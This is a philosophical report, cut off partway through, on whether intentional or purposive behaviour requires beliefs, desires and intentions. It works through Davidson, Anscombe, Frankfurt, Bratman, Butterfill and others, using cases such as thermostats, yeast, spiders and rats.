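# Does Intentional Behaviour Require Mental States? How to Tell Genuine Motives from Processing That Resembles Them

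## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A person and a thermostat can both keep a room at 20 degrees. When the room cools, the person feels the chill and turns on the heating. In the thermostat, a metal strip bends and closes a switch, which starts the boiler. The room's temperature might follow the same curve over an evening in both cases, yet most people would explain the two differently. The person acted because she believed the room was getting cold and wanted it warm, whereas the thermostat's behaviour can be explained without beliefs or wants. The question is what has to be true of a system, beyond its behaviour, before beliefs, desires or intentions explain what it does. Philosophers of mind and action have long asked this about people and animals, and it now also comes up for plants, slime moulds, bacteria and language models.

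The person seems to differ from the thermostat in three ways. She is more flexible, since she might also close a window, put on a jumper or ring the landlord. She can be wrong about the temperature. She also has a stake in the result, whereas somebody else set the thermostat's target. These differences concern how varied the behaviour is, what goes on inside the system, and where its goal comes from, so a system could resemble the person in one respect and the thermostat in another. Much of the disagreement about particular cases comes from treating these as one issue. The central word in the vocabulary also has two meanings, which adds to the confusion.

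### Two senses of "intentional"

In everyday English, an intentional act is one that somebody does on purpose. Philosophers also use the word, and especially the noun "intentionality", in a sense close to "aboutness", which Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives as the nearest synonym. To a first approximation, a thing has intentionality in this sense if it is about something. The belief that it rained in Lima yesterday has intentionality because it is about Lima and rain, though nobody does anything on purpose by having it. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the underlying picture as that of a mind aimed at its objects like a bow at targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears, loves and intentions all have intentionality, but intentions play a special part in bringing about actions.

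In this report, "intentionality" means the property of being about something. An "intentional state" is a state with this property, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. "Intentional behaviour" is behaviour done on purpose.

Aboutness differs from ordinary physical relations because it can hold even when one of the things it relates does not exist. One thing can push or heat another only if both exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never did. Similarly, a person who wants the cold room to be at 20 degrees when it is at 17 has a desire directed at a state of affairs that does not exist and may never exist.

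The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: the intention to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. An intention can exist before any behaviour does, as when a reviewer intends to write about a book she has not yet opened. A single piece of behaviour can also be intentional under one description and not another. Turning up the heating and waking the cat with the noise of the boiler may be one event, but the person only turned up the heating on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The question of whether a system behaves intentionally therefore always concerns a particular description of what it is doing.

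### Brentano's claim that aboutness marks the mental

Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in a book of 1874, held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed at an object in this way. If he was right, we have a criterion for judging hard cases, since a system has a mind if and only if at least one of its states is about something.

Critics have disputed both halves of the claim. Those who reject "all" point to pains and moods, which are not obviously about anything. Richard Rorty thought that a pain and a belief about arithmetic have nothing in common except our refusal to call them physical. Michael Tye replies that a pain does represent something, a part of the body. John Searle and Galen Strawson instead make consciousness the criterion for being mental. Searle holds that a state unavailable to consciousness is not genuinely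 mental, which would exclude many of the processes that cognitive scientists study.

The "only" half matters more here. Sentences seem to be counterexamples, since they are about things but are not minds. The usual reply is that a sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it, so its intentionality is "derived", while that of their thoughts is "original". Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that the intentionality of thoughts is itself a product of natural selection. Others have looked for aboutness in nature below the level of minds. Fred Dretske argued that a device that carries information, as a column of mercury does about temperature, already has some degree of intentionality. Ruth Millikan pointed to biological functions, which can go unfulfilled much as a belief can be false, though she did not think that a heart is *about* anything.

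Brentano's claim is least secure in the cases where a verdict would be useful, since a thermostat also has a part whose state varies with the temperature of the room. People can accept the claim and still disagree about every interesting case because they set different standards for aboutness, so it cannot serve as a quick test for minds.

### Belief, desire and intention

A belief and a desire can be about the same thing, so they must differ in some other way. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A customer fills his bag with the items on his list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the customer's list doesn't match the bag, he has made a mistake and ought to change what is in the bag, whereas the detective ought to correct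 his list.

Searle developed this into *direction of fit*. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit because it is supposed to match how things are. If the person believes that the room is at 17 degrees and it is at 20, her belief is mistaken. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit. If she wants the room at 20 and it is at 17, her desire isn't mistaken, and the room has to change to satisfy it.

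An intention, say to turn up the heating after dinner, has the same direction of fit as a desire but adds commitment. She may want a warm room and also want a small bill, and go on wanting both. Once she has settled on turning up the heating, she has an intention, and her other plans can take it for granted. Intentions also answer to beliefs in a way that desires do not. Fred Adams, a philosopher at the University of Delaware whose work is central to this subject, makes the point in a letter that Inference published as *Shining a Light on Cognition*. Nobody who believes it impossible to jump ten feet into the air unaided can rationally intend to do it. (Wanting to is another matter.)

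Adams distinguishes beliefs from intentions by their causal roles. Beliefs serve to represent how the world is, and intentions serve to do something about it. He can believe that it is raining without forming any intention as a result. Arthur Cody, whose essay prompted Adams's letter, replied that Adams had asserted the crucial point without arguing for it. Cody objected that calling beliefs and intentions "states" assumes they are conditions of something, presumably the brain, and he asked which neurological features would allow anyone to identify them. His objection has some force, since Adams offers no such features in the letter. But it applies to people as much as to machines, so it doesn't help distinguish a person from a thermostat. If Cody is right, inspecting a mechanism will not reveal a belief, and tests that look for inner states are less useful than their users suppose.

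Direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from desires among states that are already about something, but it cannot show that a state is about something. The thermostat's metal strip resembles a belief because a repairer adjusts it when it doesn't match the room's temperature. The dial setting resembles a desire because the boiler runs until the room matches it. But the strip may count as faulty only by the standards of the people who bought the thermostat to keep warm.

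### Three questions that people run together

*Is the behaviour purposive?* Behaviour is purposive if it occurs because it tends to bring about some outcome, whether or not a mental state explains it. This is a modest standard, and Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to meet it with engineering alone in a 1943 paper. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system such as a person or a thermostat acts to reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and a target state.

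Purposive behaviour includes more than intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire does not. It also describes a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that places what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call, in a further class. The ants' behaviour can have a purpose even if no ant acts intentionally.

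*Do representations control it?* A representation stands for something and can be inaccurate. Much well-organised behaviour seems to need no representation of what it achieves. *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (Dennett, 1995) describes a video in which the roboticist Maja Mataric showed her robots moving together through a laboratory. "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing," she remarked. The robots did flock, but they did not explicitly represent flocking and did not need to.

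People do similar things. A baseball outfielder can catch a high ball without working out where it will land. She runs so that the ball keeps a steady position in her field of view, and if she manages that, she ends up where it comes down. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, uses the case to argue that some problems that seem to require thought about the world can be solved by coupling perception to movement.

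*Does the system have motives of its own?* A motive here is a desire or goal that belongs to the system and explains why it acted. The outfielder has a motive because she runs in order to catch the ball, even if steering her run takes little representation. A car's navigation device arguably uses representations, since its map can be wrong about a road, but the goal of reaching the destination belongs to the driver.

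Because the two questions can have different answers, anyone making an argument has to specify which one they are answering. Showing that a plant's growth serves to bring its leaves into the light establishes a purpose, but further evidence is needed to show that the plant wants light, which is a claim about motives. It is also a mistake to infer from the absence of motives that the behaviour serves no purpose.

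### Functional analogues

Many states do some of what beliefs and desires do without being full beliefs or desires. A *functional analogue* is a state that plays part of the role of a belief or desire but that nobody has yet shown to be one.

Sims discusses some wild strains of the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* that prefer glucose but can also live on another sugar, galactose. To do so, they must first build the necessary enzymes, which uses metabolic resources. When glucose levels fall, these strains start making the enzymes before the glucose runs out. Sims suggests that the internal dynamics responsible have a descriptive content, roughly that glucose will soon be absent, and an imperative content, roughly that it is time to start on the galactose pathway. The descriptive content resembles a belief, and the imperative content somewhat resembles a desire or a command, which raises the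 question of whether the yeast believes that its glucose is running out.

One reason to take the resemblance seriously is that people tell mental states apart by their function. Adams himself distinguishes belief from intention by causal role. If playing the causal role of a belief is all it takes to be one, then any state that plays it is a belief, whether in neurons, yeast or silicon. Whether a system has beliefs then depends on how much of the role its states play. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature and helps to start the heating, like a person's belief that the room is cold. But her belief can also make her fetch a blanket for a guest or suspect that the boiler has failed, and if she liked cold rooms it would lead her to leave the heating off. A state that did all of this would be a strong candidate for a belief, but the thermostat's state shares only the link from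 cold to heating, which is very little of the role.

Even a close match in function might not be enough for a genuine mental state. On Millikan's theory, what a state is about depends on what selection shaped it, or the mechanism that produces it, to do, so two systems that now work identically could differ in content because their histories differ. On Searle's view, a mental state must also be available to consciousness. And some resemblances are just formal. *Do bacteria think*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, grants for the sake of argument that bacteria facing ecological challenges formally resemble neural networks solving problems, but denies that this makes them similar in any way that matters for cognition. It asks what would be lost by describing the bacteria without words such as "knowledge" and "problem", and answers that nothing would be, though the researchers it criticises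 think a great deal would. The same question is fair to ask of any functional analogue, but it has to be answered separately for each one.

### The argument under examination

Adams stated the argument most directly in a 2018 paper, which Sims quotes at length. Organisms such as plants and bacteria take in information about their surroundings and use it to behave in ways that keep them alive. Adams calls this "information-driven behaviour that is adjusted in response to variable environmental conditions". Taking in and using information does not require any state that is true or false of things outside the organism, and he finds no such states in plants and bacteria. Beliefs and desires have a kind of content that mere information lacks. Behaviour can therefore be adaptive, adjustable and driven by information when no belief or desire explains it, so such behaviour does not establish that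 an organism has beliefs or desires. *The Mark of the Cognitive*, an earlier work by Adams and Garrison, tied cognition to actions that are explained by the system's having reasons.

Critics often respond to a related claim rather than to the argument about content. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo take Adams to hold that plants respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way, and they reply with evidence that plant behaviour is in many ways like that of animals. If their evidence is good, it refutes the claim that plants are inflexible, but it does not answer the argument about content, which would still apply to a very flexible plant if none of its internal states could be true or false.

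Sims objects for a different reason. He agrees that intentionality is a mark of cognition but holds that it comes in degrees, from a weak kind in yeast to a strong kind that involves concepts, and he argues that cognitive scientists study the whole range. This is a serious objection to Adams's use of the word "cognition", but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about belief and desire, because Sims places conceptual content at the strong end of the range and does not attribute it to yeast. A biologist could therefore call yeast cognitive, as Sims does, and still agree with Adams that it has no beliefs.

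Deciding whether a particular system has genuine motives requires settling two questions before any testing starts. The first is whether acting for a purpose requires mental states, since if it does not, purposive behaviour alone is no evidence of them. The second is what counts as a belief or a desire, because two observers with different standards can agree on every fact about the yeast and still disagree about whether it has a mind. A sensible first test is whether a simpler mechanism accounts for the behaviour, as it does for the thermostat. If that leaves something unexplained, the next test is whether the system's internal states represent things or merely correlate with them. The third is whether the behaviour depends on a belief and a desire together, so that changing either one changes what the system does. The last is whether the goal belongs to the system or to somebody else, as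 the 20 degrees on the thermostat's dial does.

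## Whether acting for a purpose requires mental states

When the woman in the cold room turns up the heating, we explain it by saying that she wanted to be warm and believed that the dial controlled the boiler. In the 1950s many philosophers accepted such explanations but denied that they named causes. They thought that giving a person's reason makes sense of what she did by fitting it into a familiar pattern, and that causes belong to a different kind of inquiry. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. He did so in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), whose argument is still the usual starting point for the claim that acting on purpose requires mental states.

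### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

For Davidson, a reason explains an action only if it shows something that the agent saw in the action, or thought she saw. We need to know what appealed to the woman about turning the dial, not just that it appealed to her. Anyone who acts for a reason must therefore have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude a "pro attitude", and the attitude and belief together a "primary reason". The woman favours actions that warm the room, and she believes that turning the dial is one of them.

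Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, social conventions, a sense of duty and passing whims. A person can have one without judging the action worthwhile. Davidson gives the example of a man who might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not believe it is worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. In conversation, people usually mention only the pro attitude or the belief, because the other is obvious. Someone who says she is turning the dial because she is cold doesn't need to add that she thinks it will help.

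This shows only that a suitable belief and attitude are present whenever somebody acts for a reason. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles, who is in pain. He wants to spare Charles the pain, and he also wants him out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that poison will satisfy it, makes sense of the poisoning. Yet he may have acted on only one of them, and he may be wrong about which. Both desires make sense of the act, so this can't distinguish the one he acted on. Davidson concludes that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

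Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that the conclusion depends on there being no better account of the word "because". The leading alternative was that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. On this view, we understand the movement once we see it as signalling, in a setting of roads and traffic rules. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe actions, but he doesn't think this is enough to explain them. In the same setting, the driver could know that a turn was coming and that he ought to signal, but raise his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. To get the right explanation, we have to add that he raised his arm because he wanted to signal, which uses the same "because" that the alternative was meant to explain.

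Davidson's opponents also had general objections to calling reasons causes. One was that causes are events, whereas beliefs and desires are standing conditions. But we often cite a condition as a cause, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and an event is usually involved too, such as the driver noticing that he has reached the turn. Another objection was that causes fall under laws, and no law connects reasons with actions, since two people facing the same threat may do different things. Davidson replied that a causal claim implies that some law covers the case, but the law need not use the same terms as the claim. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, we don't expect the law to mention newspaper pages. The law that connects a desire with an action might similarly be a law of physics or neurology.

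This last reply partly answers Arthur Cody, who asked which neurological features would allow anyone to identify a belief. If Davidson is right, we can know that a belief caused an action without knowing which features those are, just as we can know that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. But the reply relies on our already knowing that people have beliefs, so it doesn't help settle whether a yeast cell or a plant has them.

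The argument also starts from agents who have reasons, and concerns what makes one of those reasons the one they act on. It is not meant to show that pursuing an outcome requires having reasons, so someone who accepts every step can still think that much purposive behaviour involves no beliefs or desires.

### Anscombe on descriptions and the question "Why?"

A person who flips a switch may turn on a light, illuminate a room and alert a prowler that she is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Her wish to turn on the light explains why she flipped the switch but not why she alerted the prowler. He therefore ties each primary reason to a description. A person's primary reason for an action *A* under the description *d* must consist of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property.

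The point about descriptions came from Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she proposed a test to find the descriptions under which an act is intentional. On this test, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes make as they fall asleep. It does apply if the answer is "For no particular reason", because a person who says this accepts the question and simply has no reason to give.

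Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. He is pumping to replenish the house's water supply, and he is doing that to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" describes the same activity more broadly and gives the intention with which he does what the earlier answers describe. Now suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his usual job. The chain of answers then ends at replenishing the water supply. He knowingly poisons the household, but on Anscombe's account he does not do so intentionally. This is one reason why knowing what someone expected to happen doesn't settle what they intended.

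Anscombe's view is hard to combine with Davidson's. She denied that calling an action intentional attributes to it an extra feature present at the time. She held that "intentional" refers to a form of description of events, which allowed her to speak of intention in animals. A cat can't answer the question "Why?", but we can still say that it is stalking a bird in crouching, just as we say that a person is pumping water in moving an arm. But we can describe a thermostat in the same way. It starts the boiler in closing the switch, and it warms the room in starting the boiler. Anscombe's test of asking "Why?" works for people because they can accept or reject the question, but it helps much less with animals and thermostats, which can't answer.

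Even with people, the test gives a doubtful result in one of Davidson's examples. A man writing on a pad tries to make ten carbon copies. He can't tell whether he is pressing hard enough, but he is, and so he is making ten copies intentionally. If somebody asked him why he was making ten copies, he might say that he didn't know he was. Davidson requires only that an agent know what he is doing under some description, and the man knows that he is writing.

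In a later essay, Davidson used his definition of an action, as something intentional under at least one description, to decide which accidents are actions. If someone deliberately empties her cup, thinking it holds tea, and spills coffee, the spill is her action because she emptied the cup on purpose. She has not acted if another person jogs her arm and makes her spill it. An accident is therefore an action only if the person was doing something on purpose, which requires beliefs and pro attitudes.

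### When the causes work in the wrong way

Davidson then described a case in which the right belief and desire cause the right movement, but the person does not act intentionally. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

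The deviation can also occur outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the result must come about roughly as the agent reasoned it would, and the gunman had expected a bullet to kill the victim. Davidson was unsure whether this condition solves Bennett's case, and he thought nothing of the kind could solve the climber's, where the deviation occurs between the attitudes and the movement. Even if the climber's belief and desire made him want to loosen his hold, and this second want caused the loosening, it could have done so by unnerving him further. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

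Speaks describes two responses. The modest one is to say that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way" and leave the details to science. This may be reasonable, but Davidson complained that his opponents left the word "because" unexplained, and Speaks asks whether Davidson would then have the same problem. The more ambitious response treats simple and complex actions separately. When someone does one thing by doing another, such as killing by shooting, the result must follow from a plan. When someone simply moves, the attitudes must keep guiding the movement. A climber who let go on purpose would open his fingers as far as necessary and try again if the rope caught on his glove. The frightened climber's desire starts the slip but has no further control over it.

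Guidance seems to be the right place to look, but it may not complete the analysis. A thermostat also corrects its own behaviour, so correction alone can't distinguish intentional action. If the corrections have to come from the agent's belief and desire, we can ask whether the belief and desire produce them in the right way, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Some critics have a more basic objection, which O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, calls the "disappearing agent" problem. To them, an account in which mental events cause bodily events seems to leave out anyone doing anything. Defenders answer that the mental events are the agent's own thoughts, and that a fuller account of how these thoughts guide a movement over time would remove that impression.

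The climber's case raises the standard of evidence. Suppose a biologist finds a state in an organism that resembles a desire for sugar, and shows that the state causes the organism to move. To show that the organism moves in order to get sugar, she would also need to show that the state controls how the movement proceeds, because the state might only set off the movement, as fear set off the climber's slip.

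### Explaining purpose by function or history

Other philosophers explain purpose without starting from the agent's state of mind. Ruth Millikan explains it by history, and Rowland Stout by what an action is suited to achieve. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) calls anyone who takes such a view a Teleologist, and calls those who explain purpose by the agent's mental states, including Davidson, Mentalists.

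He compares them using the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Buying them might be a good idea because Sarah likes lilies, or because she appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Both may be true, but perhaps only one explains why Ashwin bought them. For the Mentalist, Ashwin's mental states determine which one does. If he acted on the belief that Sarah likes lilies, then her liking them is his reason.

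The Teleologist asks instead what has to be true for the action to succeed in the normal way. On Millikan's theory, in Butterfill's simplified version, buying flowers has the function of cheering people up because earlier acts of that kind did so, and their success helps explain why Ashwin buys flowers now. If those successes depended on the recipients' liking lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is a normal condition for Ashwin's act to work, and so counts as his reason. Millikan thinks the history of the general mechanism that produces actions from beliefs and desires is enough, so lily-buying needs no history of its own. Stout does not appeal to history, and takes Ashwin's reasons to be the conditions under which an action of that type would be suited to achieving his purpose.

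Mentalists and Teleologists may agree about every particular case. A Teleologist can say that Ashwin has a belief about lilies and that it helped to cause what he did. The two sides disagree about which facts explain which. The Mentalist thinks that what Ashwin believes determines what his reasons are, whereas Millikan thinks that the conditions under which his actions normally succeed determine what he believes. Watching Ashwin would not show who was right, so careful observation may not decide whether a plant or an animal has reasons.

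Explanations by function can also cover things with no beliefs. Butterfill notes that Millikan sees no sharp line between purposive behaviour and behaviour that merely has a biological function. On this view, a plant's growth towards the light has a purpose because similar growth helped its ancestors to survive. The view fits the ordinary practice of biologists, but it makes so many things purposive, including the beating of a heart, that we learn little about an individual from knowing that it has a purpose.

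### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks the Mentalist and the Teleologist are each right about some actions but wrong to apply their accounts to all actions. Some actions, which he calls "information-based but unreflective", happen because they are in fact reasonable ways of getting what the agent wants. Others, "actions done for reasons", happen partly because the agent sees them as reasonable.

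Someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running is a likely example of an unreflective agent. She might have run because she could reach the bus in time, or because the driver might see her and wait, but there may have been nothing in her mind to settle which it was. She was dismayed at the thought of missing the bus, and she ran. Her running still had a purpose and was sensible.

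A follower of Davidson can reply that the runner wanted to catch the bus and believed that running would help, which is all Davidson requires. She doesn't have to think about her belief. Butterfill anticipates this reply by arguing that a belief can cause an action without supplying the agent's reason for it. He imagines a man called Richard who wants a junior colleague to think well of him. Richard believes that she is very rich, and this impression makes him favour her. But he also thinks that favouritism doesn't impress rich people. His belief about her wealth causes the favouritism but, by his own standards, gives him no reason for it. Butterfill concludes that a belief supplies a reason only if the agent sees how it supports the action, and the runner may not see this.

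Like the climber's case, this one shows that causing an action is not enough. It's less clear that it supports Butterfill's conclusion. Richard's belief fails to supply a reason because it conflicts with something else he thinks, but the runner has no such conflict. A Mentalist could require a person's beliefs to fit together in support of the action without requiring her to be aware that they do.

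Butterfill's other argument against the Mentalist draws on research with animals. Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggest that a rat may press a lever for the sake of the sugar it delivers, not merely from association. Rats probably do not think about their reasons. If so, genuinely acting for a purpose does not require awareness of reasons.

Butterfill argues against the Teleologist with the example of Tom, who is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her. Tom overtakes recklessly to do it, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is being irrational. He isn't misinformed, and he overtakes with an aim, so he isn't in a blind frenzy. Butterfill argues that a Teleologist can't call Tom irrational, because her theory identifies a person's reasons with the conditions under which his action would normally succeed. Those conditions always favour the action,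 whereas the fact that makes Tom irrational counts against overtaking.

A Teleologist might answer that overtaking has impressed people in the past, so Tom's action has a normal condition for success that does not hold here. That would explain why he fails, but not why we criticise him more than a driver who honestly thinks Ayesha likes speed. The difference between the two men is what Tom knows, so at least some judgements about action must refer to the agent's own view of it.

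O'Brien draws a similar contrast but reaches a different conclusion. A hungry cat stalking a pigeon notices a large dog, takes fright and retreats. A hungry child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks that it would be wrong to take it, and decides to leave it. Only the child treats something as a reason. O'Brien suggests that both could still belong to one general category of intentional agents, within which those able to recognise reasons form a narrower group. Whether we call these two kinds of action or one kind with a special case seems to matter less than the fact that both authors give mental states a role in each.

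The unreflective agents in Butterfill's paper lack awareness of their reasons, but they have goals and information about how to reach them. His explanation of the rat's behaviour starts from the premise that the rat intends to get sugar solution. His argument therefore shows that purposive action can occur without reflection, but not that it can occur without mental states. Anyone who cites it to support the claim that plants act purposively would need a separate argument that plants have goals in the sense that rats do.

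### Spiders, idle movements, skill and anger

In a 1978 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared human action to a spider's walking. When a spider walks across a table, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have an aim for the spider. If someone ties strings to its legs and pulls them, the legs move but the spider does not walk. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a person raising her arm and her arm merely going up. Since spiders have none of our higher faculties, he concluded that an account of what makes a movement an action can't depend on those faculties, or on any concept that doesn't apply to spiders.

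Frankfurt explained action in terms of guidance rather than prior causes. In his account, behaviour is purposive if adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise disturb its course, and it is action if the agent makes those adjustments rather than some mechanism inside the agent. The widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive, but it isn't action because the person doesn't guide it. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he would step in if it went too fast or left its lane.

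The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that all action requires deliberation, but weaker against Davidson. He could deny that the two contrasts are the same and say that the spider's walking resembles human action in only one respect. He did hold that creatures without language are not intentional agents, based on his views about language and thought. Alternatively, one could attribute to the spider a simple state that represents where it is going. Frankfurt also needs a difference between adjustments that a spider makes and adjustments that a mechanism in the spider makes, and the example of the pupil illustrates this difference without explaining it.

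Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, defends a position close to Frankfurt's. She thinks that we can understand what an agent is without bringing in a full concept of belief, and she supports this with studies of infants. György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. They then took the obstacle away. The infants looked longer at the circle making its old jump than at the circle taking a straight path, which suggests that they had expected the more efficient route. They seem to connect an action with a goal and the physical constraints, well before most psychologists credit them with an understanding of false belief. This is good evidence that people can think about goals without thinking about beliefs. It can't show that anything has goals without having beliefs, because infants might apply a simple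 idea to creatures whose behaviour has a more complicated explanation. (In this experiment they applied it to circles on a screen, which had neither.)

Idle movements raise a different difficulty. O'Brien mentions people who whistle while they work, who seem to act purposefully with no purpose in mind. Anscombe's test sorts such cases by what the person knows. A man drumming his fingers is doing so intentionally if he says he does it for no particular reason, but not if he says he hadn't noticed. If he carries on after someone points it out, the drumming becomes intentional. Davidson's theory has more trouble with the unnoticed drumming. It implies either that the man wanted to drum his fingers and believed he was doing so, which seems untrue, or that the drumming was not an action, which puts it in the same class as a twitch. Frankfurt can count it as an action because the man was guiding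 his fingers, and this seems the better account of the case.

A skilled performer can be so absorbed that she has no thoughts about her separate movements. Davidson's account doesn't require a pianist to have a new belief and a new desire for every note, which would be implausible. He says that in a continuous activity such as driving, fairly settled purposes, standards and habits shape the whole, and a steady supply of information lets the agent adjust as she goes. The pianist wants to play the piece and knows that she is playing it. That would explain the performance, while trained control of the hands, which might involve no beliefs, would explain the details. Skill is therefore a poor counterexample to the view that action requires mental states, although it shows that each movement need not have its own mental states.

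In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to acts that people do out of emotion and with no further aim, which she called "arational". For example, a woman who hates her rival scratches out the eyes in the rival's photograph. She does it on purpose, and perhaps with some care. One explanation in terms of belief and desire is that she thinks damaging the picture will hurt the rival, but few people who do such things believe in that kind of magic. Another is that she wants to relieve her feelings, but she need not be thinking of them at all. The remaining possibility is that she simply wants to scratch out the eyes.

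Davidson had already allowed for answers like this. When someone says they did something for no reason, he takes them to mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. This keeps the scratching within his theory but explains very little, because it was already plain that the woman wanted to do it. Her hatred explains much more, including why she chose that photograph and why she attacked the eyes. Hursthouse's cases count against the idea that every intentional act has a further aim, but they don't support the idea that intentional acts can occur without mental states, since hatred of a rival is itself a mental state about somebody.

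### What intention adds to desire

In 1963 Davidson thought that he could do without intentions as a separate kind of state. On that view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes his going in a way that mentions his reason. Davidson later decided that he had been wrong, because someone can intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever taking a step towards building it. That person has an intention even though there is no action to redescribe.

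Michael Bratman's planning theory, developed in the 1980s, explains what this something is. People have limited time to think and have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later, so they settle some matters in advance. For Bratman, an intention is a state that settles a matter in this way by playing three roles.

Suppose the woman with the cold room intends to replace her boiler in June. Her intention gives her a problem to solve, since she has to find an installer and the money. It also rules out other plans. She can't consistently intend to spend the same savings on a holiday, and she can dismiss the holiday without reconsidering it each time she sees an advertisement. Finally, it controls what she does. In June she makes the arrangements, checks that they are working, and looks for another installer if the first one cancels.

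A desire for a new boiler needn't do any of this. The desire is one influence on her decision, while an intention results from deciding, or at least works as if she had decided.

The three roles can occur separately, which makes them useful in judging other creatures. A spider that steers round a crumb as it crosses a table shows something like the control that an intention has over conduct, but its walk gives no sign that it has ruled out another course because that course conflicts with a plan. The spider may still want something, since planning is only one of the things that mental states make possible. But evidence that an animal wants food is not evidence that it intends, in Bratman's sense, to get some tomorrow.

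### Which behaviour needs mental states on each view

Davidson holds that every action depends on a belief and a pro attitude, even something done by accident in the course of doing something else. Reflexes, growth and the widening of a pupil aren't actions, so they don't require these attitudes. On his view, unnoticed finger-drumming and the walking of spiders either depend on such attitudes or aren't actions. Anscombe also treats intentional action as done for reasons, in a broad sense that includes having no particular reason, but she does not regard the reasons as inner causes.

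Frankfurt and Steward count a spider as an agent because they hold that action requires control by the creature itself, and that only more sophisticated kinds of action require beliefs. Millikan's account of function covers the widest range of behaviour. On her account, a plant can grow towards the light for a purpose without having mental states, and in people beliefs and desires are parts of a mechanism whose purposes come from its history. Butterfill holds that any purposive action requires a goal and some information, and that acting for reasons also requires awareness of those reasons. On Bratman's theory, commitment to a future course of action requires intentions, which are a further kind of state.

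Purposive behaviour in the modest sense, then, does not require mental states. Davidson does not argue against this, since his subject is action done for reasons. To explain a vine's growth towards a support in his way, a researcher would have to find a belief and a desire that cause and guide the growth. But his argument does not specify the minimum a state must do to count as a belief or a desire.

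## Deciding what counts as a belief or a desire

When a dog hears its owner's car, it goes to the front door and waits. Most dog owners would say the dog wants to see her and believes she is about to come in.

Whether the owners are right depends on the standard we use. Philosophers have proposed five main ones, which tie belief to successful prediction, to a profile of dispositions, to inner causes of a certain kind, to consciousness, or to language.

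Colin Allen, in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001), argues that researchers need not find the correct definition of intentionality before they study dogs. They can start from any philosopher's account, compare the cases that fall under it, and revise the account as they go. Chemists similarly picked out gold by its density, hardness and colour before they learned about its atomic structure. If they had defined gold by those early signs, they would have prejudged what it was. Allen's advice is good for a research programme, but gold turned out to have a hidden structure, and the five standards differ on, among other things, whether belief has one too.

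### Interpretation

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from how we predict behaviour. To predict what an alarm clock will do, we could take the *physical stance* and work from its materials and the laws of physics. It is easier to take the *design stance*, in which we read the clock's setting and assume it will work as designed. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. With people and chess computers, even the design stance is often impractical, so we take the *intentional stance*.

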